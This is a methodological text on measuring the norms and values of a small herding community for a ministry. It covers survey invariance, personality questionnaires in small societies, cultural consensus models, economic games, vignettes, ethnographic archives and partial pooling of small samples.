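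There is no independent measure of political influence, so the Chinese and Mexican result rests on what everyone knows about the two political systems. Eyesight can be checked more firmly, with an eye chart. Slovaks did better than Chinese respondents on the chart but rated their own sight worse, and correcting the ratings with the vignettes put the two groups back in the chart's order. The method seems useful for the ministry's question about whether elders judge fairly, because the answer depends on each respondent's standard of fairness. It adds little when people are simply asked to choose between elders and a court. To save time, King and colleagues suggest giving the vignettes to only a random part of the sample and using a statistical model to correct the other respondents' answers.

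### When equal values give unequal scores

Researchers often add up several questions to get one score, such as a score for respect for elders. They can compare two groups' scores only if the questionnaire has *measurement invariance*, meaning that it measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups. The usual model treats each answer as a straight line:

expected answer = intercept + loading × respect

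The loading is how much the answer rises when a person's respect rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone with no respect. Researchers can't observe respect or these numbers directly, so they estimate them from how people's answers to the different questions rise and fall together.

Suppose farmers and herders respect elders equally. Researchers ask both groups, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether people should follow elders' advice, whether elders should eat first, and whether the young should stand when an elder comes in. The herders live in tents too low to stand up in, so they may give the last question a lower score than the farmers do, which could make them seem to respect elders less.

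| Question | Loading, both groups | Farmers' intercept | Herders' intercept | Farmers' answer | Herders' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow elders' advice | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Elders eat first | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Stand when an elder comes in | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Average score | | | | 3.73 | 3.40 |

The whole gap between these averages comes from the height of the tents, so a report based on the averages would wrongly conclude that herders respect their elders less.

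Statisticians distinguish three levels of invariance. *Configural invariance* means that the same questions go together in both groups. It would fail if herders treated standing up as a matter of safety around the fire rather than respect. *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare relationships, such as how steeply respect rises with age. *Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts, and researchers can compare averages only if it holds. The questionnaire in the table has metric but not scalar invariance.

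To test for each level, researchers force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits the answers. If one question causes the poor fit, they can leave it out or let its intercept differ between groups. Full scalar invariance is uncommon. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study that tested a short personality questionnaire in 19 countries and found good configural invariance and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance.

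If herders choose a lower number than farmers on every question out of habit, these tests can't distinguish that habit from lower respect. The tests also need several questions about the same value, so the ministry can't run them on its single question about who should settle disputes. The ministry can still report the share of herders who choose the elders, but it would need to check for invariance before using a score to claim that herders respect elders more than farmers do, or before using a neighbouring people's score as a first guess.

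### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Some of the most widely quoted comparisons of national values come from indices that combine World Values Survey questions. One index measures "emancipative values" with 12 questions about independence in children, equality for women, tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and people's say in public life. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the main indices for invariance, meaning whether they measure the same thing across countries. They concluded that the indices do not, and that they work best in a small group of rich democracies.

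Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had developed the indices, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that this was the wrong test. The standard model assumes that a single underlying value causes all the answers, so the answers should go together everywhere. But an index can also add up different things that matter, much as a price index adds up bread and rent even though their prices need not move together. Welzel and Inglehart wanted critics to check whether a country's score predicts what theory says it should, such as democracy, which it does quite well.

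*Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) argues that an invariance test can report a problem even when people understood the question and answered truthfully. If nearly everyone in a country says that homosexuality is never justifiable, the answers hardly vary, so they can't be strongly related to other answers, and the test fails.

Meuleman and colleagues defended the tests in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), arguing that good predictions at the national level can't show that scores are free of bias. For example, if people with less schooling agree more readily, and poorer countries have less schooling, then an index made of agreement questions will vary with national income even if it measures only acquiescence, the habit of agreeing.

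Welzel and Inglehart have a point about combining answers into one score, and a failed test doesn't prove that the score is useless. But the score is no good if the questions mean different things in different societies, just as a price index would be no good if "bread" meant something different in each shop. Their strongest evidence also concerns patterns across dozens of countries, where errors peculiar to one country may cancel out. An error in the herders' score can't cancel out this way, so anyone describing a single small people should side with the critics and look at the separate questions.

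### What happened to the Big Five

Psychologists have tested few values questionnaires in small societies with little schooling, but they have tested personality questionnaires there, which use the same kind of rating questions. The most popular personality model, the Big Five, holds that people differ along five main dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Answers to dozens of questions fall into these five groups in many rich countries.

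In *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), Gurven and colleagues gave a translation of a standard 44-question Big Five personality questionnaire to 632 adults among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Answers to questions meant to measure the same trait did not group together as expected, and the scores predicted observed behaviour poorly. The results were no better when another 430 people rated their spouses. Two dimensions did emerge, which *Personality traits across countries* calls "pro-sociality" and "industriousness". People who tend to agree with everything answer reverse-worded questions inconsistently. When Gurven and colleagues removed those questions, three of the usual five traits began to appear, but the fit was still poor.

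*Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (Bailey, Walker and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result with 110 people in Paraguay. On three of the five personality dimensions, the Ache's ratings of themselves were unrelated to other people's ratings of them. *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* reports that in Burkina Faso, answers to another personality questionnaire pointed to five dimensions among people who took it in French but only three or four among those who took it in Mooré.

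Laajaj and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem on a far larger scale. According to *Exploratory Graph Analysis Failed to Reproduce the Hypothesized Functional Zoning Framework*, they analysed 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that common personality questions often failed to measure the intended traits. They also found that the questions worked much better among 198,356 people in the same countries who had taken a Big Five test online.

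*Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* raises the possibility that personality itself is organised differently in small societies. Gurven and colleagues favour this explanation for the Tsimane, among whom fewer kinds of work and company may leave less room for separate traits. As a general explanation, it is hard to reconcile with the online results, because those respondents came from the same countries. They had chosen to take the test and had probably spent longer at school, so much of the gap may come from schooling and practice with questionnaires, or from the absence of an interviewer.

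A ministry that used a ready-made questionnaire on the herders could get neat scores that mostly measure who has been to school. Before using any score, it should check that the herders' answers to questions about the same value are correlated, ask some people the same questions again a few weeks later, and compare the scores with something the herders have done.

### Schwartz's portraits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz ran into this difficulty when measuring values. His theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition go together and opposites such as tradition and stimulation conflict. In the original survey, people rated abstract phrases such as "social order" as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 to 7. About 5% of samples, mainly from less developed countries, did not fit the theory.

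When results from some places deviated from Schwartz's theory of values, he and his colleagues suspected the questions rather than the theory. For *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (2001), they wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who thinks people should do what they are told. Respondents say how much that person is like them, so they never have to think about "values". The theory then held up in places where it previously hadn't, in national samples from Italy and South Africa and among 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14.

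Schwartz also advises researchers to subtract each person's average rating over all the portraits from that person's score for each value. If one herder gives tradition 6 and averages 5, while another gives it 4 and averages 3, both get a score of +1. This removes much of the effect of agreeing with everything, but the scores then show only a person's priorities among the values, so someone who cares strongly about all ten gets the same scores as someone who cares about none.

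The portraits are the most promising ready-made questionnaire for the herders because an interviewer can play them as recordings, but they haven't solved the problem. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites research finding that Schwartz's model still fitted less well in less developed societies. The short version in the European Social Survey has only 21 portraits for ten values, and Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz acknowledge in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that the values were hard to tell apart in early tests.

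### From a questionnaire to a particular quarrel

A herder may truly rank tradition above everything else and still take his brother to court. Yao and colleagues tried to measure how far general values carry over into particular situations. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They report more than 700 participants, but their breakdown by country adds up to 924.

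Participants first answered Schwartz's 21 portraits and a second questionnaire, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work. Together they wrote more than 20,000 principles for how people in their culture should behave. They then chose realistic questions, such as whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. They could choose only questions they rated at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. For each of about 6,400 such cases, they picked and ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer. They did all this twice, once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected.

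The researchers then checked whether a person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person had ranked higher in a particular case. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity got more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.20 against 0.15), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36).

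The 53% figure probably understates what the portraits can do. Participants ranked fewer than three values per case on average, from a list prepared for that question, and a language model sorted their choices into Schwartz's ten categories, so errors could have entered at several steps. The figure is also about individuals, and a questionnaire that is nearly useless for predicting one person's decision can still give a fair picture of how two populations differ. But asking herders about land quarrels is clearly a better way to learn what they would do in one.

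A bare answer doesn't reveal the reasons for it either. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, one to ensure accuracy and the other to protect public order. A language model compared written answers with the ranked values and rated 95.3% of them consistent. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell only to 84.5%, so the ranking is some evidence of people's reasons, but weaker evidence than the first figure suggests.

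Yao and colleagues also examined an older collection of conversations in which people had picked the better of several chatbot replies. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, users cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of their comments, while they mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%. Developers who infer a community's values from such choices will mostly learn which replies people found useful.

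Other results are relevant to choosing whom to ask. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. When language models played members of a culture, their answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. The models' answers were also closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults.

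All four societies have an enormous written record, and the participants were unusual even within those societies. Local data-labelling companies recruited them, and everyone had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. The candidate questions came partly from chatbot logs, and language models had already filtered them for cultural distinctiveness, which they can only do if they know something about the culture. The herders differ on all these points. Re3Culture shows that general questionnaires predict particular judgements poorly even among people used to questionnaires, and they are unlikely to do better among people who aren't. Re3Culture can't show which situations matter to herders or how they rank their values.

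The ministry can use the method more easily than the results. It could describe two or three disputes to herders, such as a widow claiming her husband's well against his brothers, and ask who should settle each one and why. If 70% say elders should settle disputes in general but only 40% say so in the widow's case, the report should give both figures.

### Trying the questions out first

Researchers can find many of these faults by testing the questions on a few people before the survey. In a *cognitive interview*, a respondent answers a draft question and then explains how they arrived at the answer. The interviewer might ask what they took "settle" to mean, which elders they had in mind, or whether they were thinking of a real quarrel. Thinking aloud for a stranger can feel odd, so herders may find it easier to retell the question to a friend while the interviewer listens.

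A few interviews can reveal a confusing question. If a wording confuses one herder in five, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one confused person (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89). If it confuses one in ten, the chance is 65%. The ten should include people who are likely to struggle, such as old women on the pastures who speak only the herders' language. The team then rewrites the question and tries it on ten more people.

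A language model can do part of this work in minutes. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested whether one can help researchers choose which questions to include in a survey. They gave GPT-4.1 the background of each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions planned for 2026 as each person. The researchers registered its predictions in July, before interviewing began, so it couldn't have memorised the results.

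The model predicted how the questions would rank by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 against the answers 1,161 residents later gave. It was better at predicting which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88), but it could not reliably predict which would produce the most varied answers (0.31) or divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). Its simulation also overestimated how much residents knew, predicting that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland when the real figure was 56%.

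Bafna and colleagues say they did not test whether a model can replace cognitive interviews. A model would also have less to work with for the herders than it had in Baltimore, because nobody has 258 earlier answers from each herder. It can still check the draft in the national language and flag a question that asks two things at once. But the team would have to ask an old woman to learn whether she hears "make peace" or "decide who gets the well" when the recording plays.

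## Learning the norms of small communities from informants, games and ethnographic records

Floods may cut off the pastures for half the year, or the ministry may have only enough money for two researchers and one season, not 400 interviews. Even a survey that goes ahead may ask about the wrong things. Psychologists often measure how much morality matters to people by giving them nine traits of a good person, including caring, fair, honest and hardworking. A herder could rate all nine without being able to mention what he most admires. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* argues that these traits are Western choices, and that a fuller list might include devotion to parents or the "face" that a whole family can lose when one member behaves badly.

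With the community's consent, two researchers can spend a season with a few dozen herders and learn which rules the herders expect one another to follow and what they themselves think a land quarrel is about. The researchers won't come back with the percentages in the ministry's written target.

### Letting the herders make the list

*Free listing* starts with one open question, such as "What makes a good settlement of a land quarrel?" The interviewer records everything the person names, in order, without suggesting answers. Researchers did this in the 15 cultures covered by *Gods are watching and so what?*, asking people what angers a locally important god. Items that people name early are more likely to appear on other lists from the same community, so the order helps show which answers people share.

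A common way to combine the lists is to score each item by its position. In a list of L items, the item in position r gets

score = (L − r + 1) / L

and an item that the person doesn't mention gets 0. The average over everyone is the item's salience. Suppose one herder names peace between the households, then giving the land to its rightful user, then keeping outsiders away. Another names peace and then outsiders, a third names the rightful user and then peace, and a fourth names only peace. Peace scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.88. The rightful user averages 0.42 and keeping outsiders away 0.21. If longer lists from more herders looked similar, the ministry would learn that ending the quarrel may matter more to them than who ends it, which its question about elders and courts could not have shown.

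Researchers can reintroduce outsiders' categories when they sort the answers. In the study of gods, coders used 12 categories fixed beforehand and counted as moral any behaviour that benefits or harms other people. That definition is reasonable, but if a herder thought it gravely wrong to let the hearth fire go out, the coders would have put his answer in a different category.

People also tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, but open interviews about real events can reveal some of it. For *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), the lawyer Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel asked older Cheyenne people about actual disputes, including who stepped in and how each one ended. A researcher could ask the herders about the last six quarrels over grazing land. If everyone says that elders settle such quarrels, but a trader with a truck settled four of the six, the researcher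 has learned something that a list of rules would probably leave out.

### How agreement shows who knows the rules

After a few weeks of collecting lists and stories, the researchers might have 30 possible rules to check, such as "People here say that a widow keeps her husband's well." Their informants, the people who explain the community's ways to them, will disagree about some of them. The researchers have no answer key and don't know which informants are reliable.

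The *cultural consensus model*, from Romney, Weller and Batchelder's *Culture as Consensus* (1986), uses agreement among informants to estimate both a group's shared answers and how well each informant knows them. This works because people who know the same rules will give the same answers, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

The model calls an informant's knowledge competence, written D. It is the probability that the informant knows the community's answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know guesses, and with two options the guess is right half the time, so

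chance of a right answer = D + (1 − D)/2

An informant with a competence of 0.5 is therefore right 75% of the time. Two informants both know the answer with probability D₁ × D₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. This gives

share of matching answers = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to D₁D₂ = 2 × share of matching answers − 1. The researchers can count the matches without knowing a single right answer. Suppose they compare three herders.

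| Pair | Share of answers that match | Product of their competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ado and Beru | 86% | 0.72 |
| Ado and Cala | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Beru and Cala | 70% | 0.40 |

Multiplying Ado's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ado's competence: 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81. Ado's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Beru's 0.8 and Cala's 0.5. With 20 informants there are 190 pairs and only 20 unknowns. No set of competences will fit every pair exactly, so the researchers use factor analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the set that fits best.

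Competence then determines how much each answer counts. Before hearing anyone, the researchers treat "yes" and "no" as equally likely to be the community's answer. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by the chance that the informant is right divided by the chance that they are wrong, and each "no" divides the odds by the same ratio. An informant with a competence of 0.5 has a 0.75 chance of being right, so the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. If eight of ten such informants say "yes" and two say "no", the odds are 3⁸/3², or 729 to 1. A "yes" from Ado, who is more knowledgeable, multiplies the odds by 19, enough to outweigh a "no" from each of two people like Cala.

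### Tests of the model

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students in California 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and estimated each student's competence only from how well the students' answers matched each other. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with competence calculated from the real answers. The model recovered the right answer to every question but one, about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong. With just four students, two of whom had rather low competence, it got 37 of the 40 right.

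The method's main attraction is that it needs few informants. If their average competence is 0.7, nine are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. If it is 0.5, 23 are needed. Romney and colleagues warn that these are minimum figures and that the model probably doesn't apply where competence is much lower.

Individual scores can be inaccurate even when the result for the group is good. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* warns that differences in competence scores may not reflect real differences in knowledge. If every herder had a competence of 0.5 and answered 30 questions, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.16, even if the researchers knew the right answers. Some herders would look like experts and others nearly ignorant. It would be a mistake to pick the "best informant" from such scores and interview only that person.

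### One shared culture, or several

The model assumes that all the informants are answering from the same set of rules. Researchers check this by calculating the *eigenvalues* of the table of corrected matches between pairs of informants. The largest eigenvalue shows how much of the agreement a single factor, here competence, explains, and the next shows how much a second factor would explain. If the informants share one set of answers, the largest eigenvalue should be several times the second, and nobody should have a clearly negative competence. For the 41 students, the two largest eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

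The check can catch outsiders' mistakes. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America share a system of beliefs about which illnesses need "hot" remedies and which need "cold" ones. Weller asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town which of 27 diseases were contagious, and 23 people which needed hot or cold medicine. On contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. On hot and cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. Weller and her co-authors then analysed the other 12 separately, in case the town had two traditions, but found no common pattern among them either, so the informants did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

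Where there really are several traditions, researchers can use a model with several answer keys, in which each person answers from just one. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes such models and adds a way to predict answers to questions nobody has asked, using a neural network's numerical descriptions of words or pictures. This could save time with well-documented subjects, but for the herders it would again mean relying on text written about other people.

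A small subgroup can also go unnoticed. Suppose 17 of 20 informants follow one set of rules, three widows follow another that differs on ten of the 30 questions, and everyone knows their own rules perfectly. The first eigenvalue is about 17.4 and the second 2.6, so the data pass the check easily. The model then gives each widow a competence of less than 0.4, so it treats her knowledge of widows' rights as ignorance and gives her answers little weight. Researchers should compare the answers of women and men, and of rich and poor, before they trust a single answer key. If they interview only clan heads, the check can't detect that anyone is missing.

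The model also assumes that people answer independently. If the eight herders who said "yes" had all just heard the answer from the same clan head, they should count as one informant, and the odds would shift from 729 to 1 in favour of "yes" to 3 to 1 against. Interviews therefore need to be private, which is difficult in a camp where a visitor draws a crowd.

### Why the model can't count supporters

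The model estimates what the rule is, not how many people approve of it. Romney and colleagues say it is meant for shared beliefs and that preferences need other models. Informants should therefore be asked what people in their community expect rather than what they themselves would like, as in the written target's question about blame for going to court.

If researchers use the model on opinions anyway, it can turn a narrow majority into near certainty. Suppose 100 herders on the pastures say whether they personally favour the elders, and 54 say yes. If their estimated competence is 0.5, the odds in favour of "yes" are 3⁵⁴/3⁴⁶, or 6,561 to 1. Someone who reads this as strong support will overlook the 46 who said no. If all the questions were this divisive, estimated competence would be near zero and the error would be obvious. But one divisive question among 29 on which people agree could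 easily go unnoticed, because the model assumes that each person has the same competence on every question.

Researchers have also treated language models as informants. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten models World Values Survey questions about ten countries, using six different prompts, and applied a version of consensus analysis to the 60 sets of answers. On most subjects, the models agreed with one another more than the country's people did. On science and technology, the models' shared answer matched the people's on only 36% of questions in the more ethnically diverse countries and 48% in the others. On religious values, it matched on 100% in the more diverse countries and 80% in the others, but even there the models' answers overstated how far people agree. The survey asks for opinions, so competence here means only closeness to the majority's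 answers.

One would expect this if the models had learned from much the same text. Ten models are more like ten people who have read the same newspaper than ten independent informants, so their agreement is poor evidence that they contain any accurate information about the herders.

### Dividing a day's wage

An informant may say that people follow the rules more closely than they do. In economic games, researchers can instead observe how people act with real money at stake. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a second, anonymous player. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the first game and accept any offer in the second.

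Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran these games and others in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, small farmers and four groups of nomadic herders. University students usually offer 40–45% in the ultimatum game and refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru, to well over half, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society's members behaved as though they cared only about money. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where daily work depended more on cooperation, but a person's own age, sex or wealth didn't consistently predict what they did.

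Henrich et al. (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, report a second round with 2,148 participants in 15 populations. The sum at stake was a day's local wage. A new game added a third player, who could pay to punish the first. For example, if the first player keeps 90 out of 100, the third can give up 10 of their own 50 to reduce the first player's share by 30. The first player then ends with 60, the second with 10 and the third with 40.

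The researchers measured market integration as the share of a community's calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. In communities where this share was 20 percentage points higher, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher. Muslims and Christians made offers about 6 to 10 points higher, although this result was less consistent across the games. People in larger communities punished more.

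These averages show that a researcher can learn little from a word like "herders". The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, bought none of their food, but two herding peoples in Kenya, the Orma and the Samburu, bought about 70% of theirs. If the ministry's herders sell animals and buy grain, they may behave more like traders than like the isolated people an official imagines.

### Do games measure values?

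Some results are hard to explain unless players brought rules from daily life into the game. Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, which makes sense because accepting a large gift in their societies can put a person under an obligation. Orma players named a game about contributing to a common fund after *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as a village school. Henrich and colleagues conclude that play in many of the societies reflected everyday patterns of interaction.

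If players decide what to do by working out which familiar situation the game resembles, describing the game differently should change what they do. The anthropologist Carolyn Lesorogol tested this among Samburu herders in *Bringing Norms In* (2007). When she presented the dictator game as sharing the meat of a goat, people's offers moved towards what custom prescribes for meat. Neither version's offers measure how generous the Samburu are in general.

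People's choices in a game may also differ from what they do outside it. Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking compared the two among the Tsimane of Bolivia in *Collective Action in Action* (2008). People who gave more in the games did not consistently share more food or do more for the village.

Henrich's group chose cash and anonymity partly because these cues suit the norms people apply to strangers, and the games seem well designed for that purpose. The group acknowledges that players may doubt the anonymity or worry about what the experimenter thinks of them. In Sierra Leone, people gave away more money when a white foreigner was present. The games probably show how people in a community interpret an unfamiliar exchange with a stranger. A land quarrel is almost the opposite, because the two households know each other and will remain neighbours. The ministry would learn little about elders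 from a dictator game, and more from letting real disputants choose who hears their case and recording their choices.

### Stories about wrongdoing

Researchers can also ask people to judge a wrong described in a short story, or vignette. Vignettes are inexpensive, and changing one detail at a time shows which details affect people's judgments. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues read vignettes to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities, one in Los Angeles and the other in rural Ukraine. The stories were about theft, physical harm, poisoning and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose, and in others by accident or mistake. For example, a man takes someone else's bag because he thinks it is his own.

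People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but how much varied widely. Intentions made the most difference in the two Western communities and the least on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that law in Europe and the United States treats a person's reasons as central to blame. A language model trained mostly on Western text will probably do the same, so a herder whose cattle got into a neighbour's field by accident might get advice from it that he owes the neighbour little.

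People who punish accidents may still understand intentions and care about them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe an example from Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. They believe that innocent people suffer for it, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But when Astuti and Bloch looked at how people reason about other wrongs, and then more closely at incest itself, they found that people clearly understood whether someone had meant to do it. People were considering both who was to blame and what would become of society if such things happened.

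A researcher who asks only "How bad was it?" can't tell these apart. For the herders, the story might be about a man who grazes his animals on another household's land. Half of them, chosen at random, would hear that he knew whose land it was, and the other half that he was mistaken. The interviewer should then ask separately how much he is to blame, what he owes and who should decide. If his mistake reduces the blame but not the payment, the herders care about intentions but think that damage must be paid for either way.

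Other details are worth varying too. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies generally condemned wrongs less if they happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of them. If herders think a land seizure is wrong until they hear that the elders allowed it, then the elders' approval is part of the rule. Knowing that would be more useful than knowing how many people say they respect elders.

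Researchers sometimes use imported stories because they allow comparisons with other countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a horticultural community in Nicaragua readily accepted utilitarian solutions to trolley problems, in which causing one person's death can save several others from a runaway vehicle. The result is interesting for theories of moral reasoning, but it doesn't help a ministry that wants to know the community's norms for using wells and pastures.

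### Records that already exist

Someone may have described the herders, or a people like them, long before the ministry took an interest. The Human Relations Area Files, based at Yale University, has collected books and articles about hundreds of societies since 1949 and indexes each paragraph by subject, so a researcher can find everything it holds on inheritance among a particular people in an afternoon. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which George Murdock and Douglas White published in 1969, lists 186 societies, each tied to a particular place and date. Other researchers have since coded the descriptions of these societies into hundreds of variables on subjects such as marriage, warfare and inheritance.

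Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used the Human Relations Area Files for *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched records on 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 such judgements, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

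This is strong evidence that people almost everywhere approve of cooperation, but it is much less helpful for describing any one society. When a widow claims her husband's well against his brothers, respect for property conflicts with loyalty to kin and perhaps with deference to elders. The herders almost certainly value all three, and the ministry needs to know which takes priority. Records that don't mention fairness are also hard to interpret, because the ethnographer may simply not have written about it.

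*Moral Universals* (2024), by Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry, extended the search to all 256 societies then in the collection. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count them in passages about morality. The counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand coding, and most of the values appeared in most societies. Counting is fast and anyone can repeat it, but the words counted are the ethnographer's. A passage that mentions "obedience" ten times may be about a people who prize it or a mission school that complained about the lack of it.

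Folktales are closer to what people say to one another, and a society doesn't need writing to have them. In *Folklore* (2021), the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue used the folklorist Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of 2,564 story elements, which records the ones that appear in the oral traditions of each of 958 groups. They found that groups whose stories more often punish tricksters are more trusting today, and that groups whose tales show men as dominant tend to give women a lower position. These are correlations across many groups, and the catalogue records only whether a story element is present, not how listeners interpret it. For example, herders could enjoy a tale about a boy who outwits a greedy elder and still take every quarrel to the elders.

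### Who wrote the record, and when

Two competent observers can describe the same place very differently. Romney and colleagues mention the dispute between Margaret Mead and Derek Freeman over Samoa, and Robert Redfield's and Oscar Lewis's contrasting accounts of Tepoztlán in Mexico. Redfield described a harmonious village, but about 17 years later Lewis found fear and conflict there. The village had changed in the meantime, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

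Comparing many accounts can show how the observer affects the description. In *Data Quality Control* (1962), the anthropologist Raoul Naroll compared how long ethnographers had stayed with what they reported. Those who stayed for at least a year were more likely to report that people blamed misfortunes on witchcraft, presumably because people take time to start talking about it. Anyone who uses an old account of the herders should find out how long the writer stayed, whether they spoke the language, who paid for the visit and whether they ever talked to women.

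Many of the descriptions are also old. Murdock and White chose early dates for many societies, to describe them before colonial rule and trade had changed them further, and their sample includes the Babylonians of Hammurabi's time. A district officer who wrote in 1931 that the herders obeyed their elders in everything was writing before they had land titles, mobile phones or sons with jobs in town. A model that learns from his report may describe the herders as if this were still true.

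Another difficulty with using many societies at once is that they aren't independent cases, because neighbouring peoples borrow customs from one another and related peoples inherit them from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. The formula for clustered interviews gives a rough estimate of its size. Suppose 18 of 20 herding peoples leave land disputes to elders, but the 20 come from four language families of five peoples each, with a correlation of 0.6 within families. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.4, so the 20 peoples provide about as much information as six unrelated ones. Murdock and White tried to avoid the problem by taking only one society from each group of closely related ones, though even distant neighbours may have influenced one another.

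Relatedness matters less if the ministry only wants a first guess about its own herders. A people that split from them two centuries ago is then the best case to use, because the two are related. The guess still needs checking. A researcher could read the officer's 1931 account to the oldest herders, in private and one at a time, and ask them what he got wrong and what has changed since.

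## Estimating values from a few respondents

The ministry may never get its 400 interviews. Suppose it has only a national survey that reached 36 herders. Because their answers are clustered, they give about as much information as 22 independent ones. Of the 36, 25 (69%) say that elders should settle land disputes. In surveys of neighbouring herding peoples, an average of 50% say the same of their own elders. The herders' figure has a margin of error of 19 points because the survey reached so few of them. The neighbours' average is more precise, but it doesn't measure the views of the herders the ministry wants to know about.

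*Partial pooling* estimates a group's value by combining its own data with data from similar groups, weighted by how informative each is. The result lies between 50% and 69%, depending mostly on how much neighbouring peoples tend to differ.

### How much weight 36 answers deserve

The usual formula is

weight on the group's own data = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance)

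The between-group variance measures how much peoples really differ from one another. The sampling variance measures how much the herders' figure would change from one sample to the next. Here the sampling variance is 0.69 × 0.31 / 22, or about 0.0097.

If support for elders differs between peoples with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the between-group variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The herders' answers get a weight of 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0096), or 0.70, and the neighbours' average gets the other 0.30. The estimate is 0.70 × 69% + 0.30 × 50%, or about 63%. Its variance is the herders' weight times the sampling variance, 0.70 × 0.0096, which gives a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability that most herders favour the elders is about 95%.

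If peoples differ by only 5 points, the weight on the herders' answers falls to 0.21. The estimate drops to 54% and the probability of a majority drops to 82%. The table also includes two cases in which the neighbours average 35%.

| Neighbours' average | Standard deviation between peoples | Weight on herders' answers | Estimate | Probability of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 0.70 | 64% | 95% |
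| 50% | 5 points | 0.21 | 54% | 82% |
| 35% | 15 points | 0.70 | 59% | 87% |
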